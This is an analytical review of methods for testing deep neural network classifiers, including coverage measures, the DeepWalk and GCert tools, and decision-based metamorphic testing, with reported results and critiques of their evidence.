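Neuron coverage, one of several measures of coverage, treats each neuron separately. The tester rescales each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counts a neuron as covered once some test pushes it above a threshold, here 0.75. If the tests do this for 600 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 60%. Yuan, Pang and Wang presented an alternative called NLC at the ICSE conference in 2023. It measures the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, so its value can change when a test produces a new combination of outputs, even if no further neuron crosses the threshold. NLC has no maximum value.

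Testers use coverage as a guide because they expect to find more errors by exercising more of a network's behaviour. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on such methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and list the link between coverage of a network's internals and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Errors found in images, speech and sentences

Yuan and colleagues compared DeepWalk with four tools that alter pixels or apply changes such as rotation and blurring. Every tool had the same seeds and six hours to test each ImageNet classifier. These are the numbers of error-triggering inputs for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier:

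| Tool | Guided by neuron coverage | Guided by NLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWalk | 19,679 | 65,387 |
| DeepWalk without T | 7,337 | 32,134 |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 22,311 |
| DeepSmart | 3,963 | 29,336 |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 4,979 |
| DeepTest | 614 | 4,001 |

The comparison excludes images with impossible pixel values, which made up 41% to 77% of the other tools' ImageNet output without a check for them. When guided by neuron coverage, DeepWalk without T did no better than DeepHunter, so the full DeepWalk's lead there came from learning which directions to move in. The choice of coverage measure mattered about as much as the choice of tool, since DeepHunter guided by NLC found more errors than DeepWalk guided by neuron coverage.

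A high error count may include many versions of the same mistake, and Wang's group later argued against judging tools by such counts. To check variety, Yuan and colleagues report that DeepWalk's errors on ResNet-50 covered 849 classes, against 691 for DeepHunter. Based on a note to the results, these appear to be the wrong labels that the classifier gave, which it could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although the experiments used only 100 of them. A tool that triggers more errors will tend to collect more wrong labels anyway.

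Retraining gives better evidence that the inputs were useful. Training on all of DeepWalk's error-triggering inputs raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 83.28%, while training on DeepHunter's raised it to 78.86%. But DeepWalk supplied far more inputs. With a random 7,000 of them, close to DeepHunter's 7,455, accuracy reached 80.75%, about two points higher than with DeepHunter's. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier was already 93.77% accurate, training on all of DeepWalk's inputs raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

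Other tasks needed different rules, because moving along the manifold can change the correct answer. In a driving scene, it may bend the road and so change the correct steering angle. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave each new scene to three steering models and counted disagreements. They found 15,547, while DeepRoad, an earlier tool, produced 2,375 by adding rain. Steering usually allows a small range of correct angles, so the models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

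DeepWalk freely changes the meaning of sentences. One seed produced both "a child walking to school in red" and "the girl is studying away from her". The test translates each new sentence into German and back into English, and reports an error if the result scores zero on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It reported 4,011 errors. In one case, a sentence about a black dog carrying a metal to a man came back as one about a black dog holding a man. The translation is wrong, though the original hardly makes sense either. A correct paraphrase of a short sentence can also score zero, so some of the reports may be false.

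Testing speech was closer to testing images. DeepWalk turned one-second recordings of spoken digits into pictures of frequency over time and moved each picture along the manifold of its digit. It found 1,449 errors in a speech classifier, and retraining the classifier raised its accuracy from 93.96% to 94.52%.

### Do people recognize the generated images?

Yuan and colleagues judged the validity of the ImageNet pictures with two automatic scores. They thought there were too many pictures to check by hand and that people might disagree about them, but they could have asked people to rate a random sample. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier recognizes each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. DeepWalk scored 33.87 and DeepHunter 21.21. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.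 DeepWalk scored 54.31 and DeepHunter 70.13.

DeepWalk's pictures have the better scores, but these scores do not establish that each picture kept its label. DeepWalk's generator also learned from the same photographs used as the standard of comparison. Tanielian and colleagues had already argued that FID is unsuited to data that fall into separate groups, and had used precision and recall instead. Those measures correspond directly to α and β, but Yuan and colleagues do not report them.

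Wang's group later found a case in which the two scores disagreed. In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied edits that follow a written instruction, such as "Dress the dog with clothes." Three multimodal language models, including GPT-4V, described the edited picture, and an image generator drew it from the description. A fourth system, InstP2P, applied the instruction directly. On four kinds of edit to dog photographs, InstP2P had the best Inception Score (23.93, against 13.71 to 14.82 for the other three) and the worst FID (93.95, against 88.09 to 89.65). The researchers attribute the disagreement to both scores mixing validity with diversity.

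They also had 20 doctoral students rate the pictures from 0 to 5 on whether each picture followed the instruction, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the whole picture was valid. Two students rated each type of edit, on 50 original photographs. On the four dog edits, InstP2P averaged 3.9 for validity and the other systems 3.4 to 3.7, a much smaller difference than in the Inception Scores.

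Validity alone does not make an image a useful test. When the instruction was to make a street scene snowy, InstP2P scored 4.9 for validity but 0.1 for following the instruction, because it usually returned the photograph unchanged, which tests nothing new. All four systems also failed to rotate images, which ordinary software does exactly. They were better at adding glasses to a dog, with validity ratings of 4.0 to 4.5.

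In one edit in the study, which resembles DeepWalk's, a GAN closed the eyes of people in portraits. The students rated the edit 4.1 for following the instruction and 4.4 for validity. These ratings are encouraging for GAN-based changes, but they cover only one edit to carefully aligned faces, which are much more uniform than ImageNet photographs.

Across three image classifiers, the four instruction-based dog edits caused mistakes on 0.8% to 13.2% of the pictures, depending on the edit and the system that made it. The editing systems were old by the time the journal version of *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (2026) appeared, so their failures are weak evidence about current image editors. The journal version adds a reusable benchmark and measures designed for instruction-based edits.

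Evidence from outside the group is favourable but comes from the makers of other tools. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and Quattrocchi, 2025) combines language models with a diffusion model to alter ImageNet photographs and driving scenes. It reports that 2,500 participants found the images valid and realistic, with high agreement. This supports using diffusion models, which DeepWalk's designers had avoided, but it does not test DeepWalk's own images.

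Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, deliberately move towards another class, which DeepWalk tries to avoid. Their tool, ARGUS, mixes the coordinates of two pictures:

z_new = λz_other + (1 − λ)z_original.

It then uses two more networks to keep the result close to real data. Duan and colleagues report error rates of up to about 62%, as much as four times those of the best competing tool, and more realistic pictures. They intend to add only a small part of the other class, so that the original label still applies. But as λ grows, a dog mixed with a cat becomes harder for anyone to identify, and a classifier that outputs "cat" may not be wrong.

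## Faults that consistent predictions can hide

Most metamorphic tests of image classifiers compare only the labels given before and after an image is changed, so a classifier passes even if it gives the same label for a worse reason. In *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022) describe a photograph of a hummingbird beside a flower. A classifier labels it "hummingbird" because of the bird's head and body. When the photograph is rotated 90 degrees, the label stays the same, but the classifier now relies on the flower, whose outline is similar to the hovering bird's. The researchers then erased everything except the flower, and the classifier still labelled the image "hummingbird".

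Wang and colleagues define a classifier's decision as the regions of an image that support its label. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph "hummingbird" but bases that label on a flower will probably mislabel other photographs. Luck hides such faults more often when there are few labels to choose from. If noise makes a classifier ignore the animal and guess between "cat" and "dog", it will still be right half the time.

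A change to a photograph can have four outcomes:

| | Same decision | Different decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same label** | No fault found | Hidden fault |
| **Different label** | Supposedly impossible | Fault that ordinary tests find |

The new metamorphic relation therefore has two parts. The label must stay the same, and the regions behind it must overlap enough.

### From pixel scores to regions

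To compare decisions, a tester first has to find them. Yuan and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. DeepLIFT, an existing attribution method, gives every pixel a score for its contribution to the label. It compares the classifier's output for the photograph with its output for a reference image, and divides the difference among the pixels. If c_p is the score of pixel p and Δ is the difference, then Σ c_p = Δ.
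2. Otsu's method picks a cut-off score for each photograph. It splits the pixels into two groups so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible. The pixels in the higher group count as supporting the label.
3. Two standard image operations turn these pixels into regions. Closing expands the supporting areas and then shrinks them, which fills small holes. Opening shrinks them and then expands them, which removes isolated specks.
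4. They measure how far the regions before and after the change overlap, as shared area divided by total area (intersection over union, or IoU). If the photograph was rotated or shifted, the regions are first moved back.

Suppose the regions cover 600 pixels before the change and 500 after it, with 100 pixels in common. Together they cover 600 + 500 − 100 = 1,000 pixels, so the overlap is 100/1,000 = 0.1.

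The third step matters because supporting pixels are usually scattered over the whole photograph, and a few of them may change without affecting anything important. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring by area can miss small, critical regions. Suppose a classifier recognizes an ambulance by its wheels, siren and cross, which together cover 1,000 pixels, and then stops using the cross, which covers 50 of them. The overlap is still 0.95, although the cross distinguishes the ambulance from a police car.

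### Ten classifiers and 10,000 human judgements

The researchers tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet, three on CIFAR-10 and two on handwritten digits. They used five types of mutation: pixel changes such as blurring, geometric changes such as rotation, weather filters, artistic styles, and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to mislead the classifier.

To decide how much overlap was enough, Yuan and colleagues showed people the regions from pairs of ImageNet photographs that had received the same label. Fifteen doctoral students gave 7,500 answers on whether the two decisions were the same, with three students judging each pair. Ten other students gave 2,500 answers after seeing the regions for only two seconds. Nearly everyone called the decisions different when the overlap was below 0.2, so the team recommends a threshold of about that value.

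The predicted label changed for only about 1.5% of the mutated images. Among the rest, 20% to 30% had an overlap below 0.2. For every 1,000 mutated images, an ordinary test would find about 15 faults, and the new test would find roughly 200 to 300 more.

Geometric changes produced the largest share of overlaps below 0.2. Adversarial perturbations produced the largest share with no overlap at all, though in many other cases they left the regions unchanged. Pixel changes and weather filters had less effect, with most overlaps around 0.5.

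The results varied more with a classifier's architecture than with its training data. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should fix these faults by changing the architecture instead of just adding data. But the same pattern could appear if DeepLIFT's scores were more stable for some architectures than for others.

The extra check also takes time. On one graphics card, ResNet-50 processed about 6,000 ImageNet pictures a minute without it and 1,600 with it.

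### Does a low overlap prove a fault?

The human judgements do not show whether the classifier was wrong to use the second set of regions, because the students judged only whether the two sets were the same. If a photograph shows two hummingbirds, a classifier might rely on the left one before a change and the right one after it. The overlap would be zero, but both birds are good evidence for the label.

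Yuan and colleagues accept that their test may seem too strict, but argue that a lost region could seriously affect other systems, such as those for tracking objects or driving, that reuse a classifier's internal features. This is a good reason to investigate a shift, though it doesn't show that the shift is an error.

They also say that the same decision cannot lead to a different label, because this would violate the nature of a neural network. That would be true if a decision included everything the network used, but overlap compares only the locations of the regions the network relied on. An artistic filter can recolour a dog's coat without moving it, so a classifier that relies on the coat before and after filtering may name a different breed.

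The evidence that a pair cannot have the same decision but different labels is that the overlap was below 0.8 whenever the label changed. But with a threshold of 0.2, a pair with an overlap of 0.5 counts as having the same decision, even if its labels differ.

The test also depends on DeepLIFT finding the right regions. Yuan and colleagues checked this by masking parts of the original and mutated images. When they masked everything except the regions, 95.8% to 97.6% of labels stayed the same. When they masked only the regions, every label changed on ImageNet, and 91.8% to 93.8% changed on the two smaller datasets. With the raw DeepLIFT pixels, both figures were only about 50%.

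For ImageNet, the first result is more convincing than the second, because a classifier with 1,000 labels would rarely give a meaningless fragment the original label by chance. In the second, covering part of a photograph can change the label just by making the picture look strange. Masking random regions of the same size would have shown how often this happens, but the researchers do not report such a comparison.

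A study of breast scans shows how much the masking method can matter. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed the supposedly important patches first and measured how quickly a classifier lost confidence, with lower scores meaning a faster loss. When they painted the patches black, the attribution methods scored 0.346 to 0.358, about the same as random removal (0.355). When they instead excluded the patches from the network's calculations, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. The study covers only one classifier, which was right 57% of the time. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents a newer attribution method, repeats its masking test with blurred patches because the choice of replacement affects the results.

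Even if a region alone produces the right label, the classifier may not have used it in the same way in the full photograph. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for pixels that would produce a classifier's original label when the rest of the image was hidden. They then switched off the internal features that had supported the label in the full image. About 79% to 82% of the score for reproducing the label remained, so the selected pixels were producing the label mostly through other features. Zhang and McMillan chose these pixels to get a high score, whereas DeepLIFT does not select pixels that way. Their result shows that a masking check can mislead, but not that it did so in the 2022 study.

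DeepLIFT itself may also be unreliable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that it can give different scores to features that carry the same information. *DeepFaith* (2025) introduces a competing method and ranks DeepLIFT well below it on ImageNet classifiers. Yuan and colleagues knew that more precise methods existed but chose DeepLIFT because it was faster. They argue that its errors affect individual pixels, that merging pixels into regions reduces them, and that only a very low overlap counts as a fault.

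This handles scattered errors well, but not an error that moves a whole region. If both of a bird's wings support the label, a small change to the photograph might shift DeepLIFT's credit from one wing to the other. A low overlap alone doesn't show whether the weakness is in the attribution method or the network, and Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, call for tests that separate the two.

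### Keeping or removing the object

An earlier method, from *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), uses labelled object outlines instead of attribution. Its two relations are that the result should be similar if the background changes but the object stays, and different if the object disappears but the background stays.

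For classifiers, they combine the probability of the correct label with its rank among all labels. Let p and j be the probability and rank before the change, and p′ and j′ the values after it. The score for changing the background is

[1 − max(0, p − p′)/p] × [1 − max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)],

and the score for removing the object is

[max(0, p − p′)/p] × [max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)].

Suppose a classifier gives "mouse" a probability of 0.8 and ranks it first. When the background is replaced, the probability falls to 0.4 but the label stays first, so the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When the mouse is removed, the probability falls to 0.08 and the label drops to fifth, so the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The average, 0.61, is the object-relevancy score. In practice, Tian and colleagues averaged over many backgrounds and ways of removing the object.

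They tested ten classifiers and counted a label as correct if it was among the top five. Between 5.3% and 6.7% of correct classifications had a probability of at least 0.5 but an object-relevancy score of 0.5 or less. For ten object detectors, the equivalent share of correctly located objects was 8.5% to 29.1%.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, later checked violations by hand. For classifiers that give each image one label, 96.4% of the violations were genuine when the tests kept the object and changed the background, but only 64.1% were genuine when the tests altered the object. The false alarms came mainly from poor annotations. For example, if a dataset outlines only one of two mice in an image, removing the outlined mouse leaves the other, so "mouse" is still a correct label.

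Tian's relations are harder to use on new photographs because they need outlines, but they can find a fault that decision-based testing misses. A classifier that relies on the flower both before and after rotation passes the 2022 test because its decision is consistent, much as a model that always answers "0" passes many counting tests. Tian's relations can expose this fault because the classifier would still give the same label with the bird removed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that finding such consistent mistakes probably requires human annotation.

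### Many errors from one weakness

Like DeepWalk's error counts, the 20% to 30% share of hidden faults may include many cases of the same weakness. *See the Forest, not Trees* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2024) proposes counting the kinds of change that cause errors rather than the individual errors. If rotation causes 500 errors, they count as one "erroneous property".

The researchers prepared 1,988 kinds of change for each of eight networks, mostly with generative models, and chose only changes that could cause errors. Using 1,000 kinds instead of 10 did not produce more error-triggering inputs. Tests guided by coverage or similar measures kept reusing changes that had already caused errors, and had still not found some kinds after 10,000 attempts. When the researchers made the tests always choose a kind that had not yet caused an error, the tests usually found every kind in fewer than two attempts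 per kind.

The same imbalance affects repair, because developers usually retrain a network on all the error-triggering inputs together. If 900 of those inputs involve rotation and 100 involve closed eyes, rotation has nine times as much influence on the average training loss. Yuan and colleagues calculate a separate average loss for each kind of change and add the averages together, which gives rotation and closed eyes equal weight.

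To compare ordinary retraining with the new method, the researchers applied each kind of change at random and measured how often it caused an error. For the worst kind of change in each network, the failure rate averaged 81.2% before repair. Ordinary retraining raised that average to 93.0%, and the new method lowered it to 62.3%. Ordinary retraining raised the worst-case rate in seven of the eight networks.

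Counting properties gives a change that rarely causes an error the same weight as one that usually does. To estimate the risk in use, a developer still needs to know the failure rate for each change and how common that change is. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers should search directly for inputs likely to be misclassified instead of trying to make tests diverse.

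### Covering every step of a change

All these methods test a sample of changed images. A classifier might pass at rotations of 10 and 15 degrees but fail at 12.3. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCert, which checks a whole range of changes at once.

GCert uses a generative model, as DeepWalk does, but treats a change as a straight line through the model's coordinates. If z is the point for the original picture, s is the direction of the change and δ is its size, the generator G draws

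x′ = G(z + δs), for every δ from 0 to δ_max.

For a rotation of up to 30 degrees, one end of the line gives the original picture and the other gives the picture turned by 30 degrees. GCert passes the whole line through the generator and then the classifier. If both are piecewise linear, they can bend the line only at separate points, so the result is a chain of straight pieces. The label cannot change if every piece lies on the correct side of the boundary between labels.

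With this method, the researchers calculated how far 100 handwritten digits could turn before small classifiers changed their labels. The average was 41.1 degrees for a simple three-layer network and 72.3 degrees for a six-layer network with convolutional layers, which are designed for images. Training the larger network on rotated, shifted and resized digits raised its average to 90.0 degrees. Each calculation took less than four seconds.

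The guarantee applies to the pictures the generator produces, so it covers real rotations only if the generator reproduces them accurately. It also assumes that moving along the line changes one property smoothly without changing anything else. Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator to make changes smooth, and they separate the directions mathematically. They found no failures of smoothness in thousands of sampled digits, but a sample cannot rule them out.

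GCert has to use approximations for larger images. For driving scenes, it certified 70.9% of images in heavy simulated rain and 61.7% in heavy fog. The uncertified images may include real errors, but also cases where the approximation was too rough to prove the steering decision safe. Because GCert checks only the output, it could certify the hummingbird classifier for a full range of rotations even if the classifier switched from relying on the bird to relying on the flower as the image rotated.
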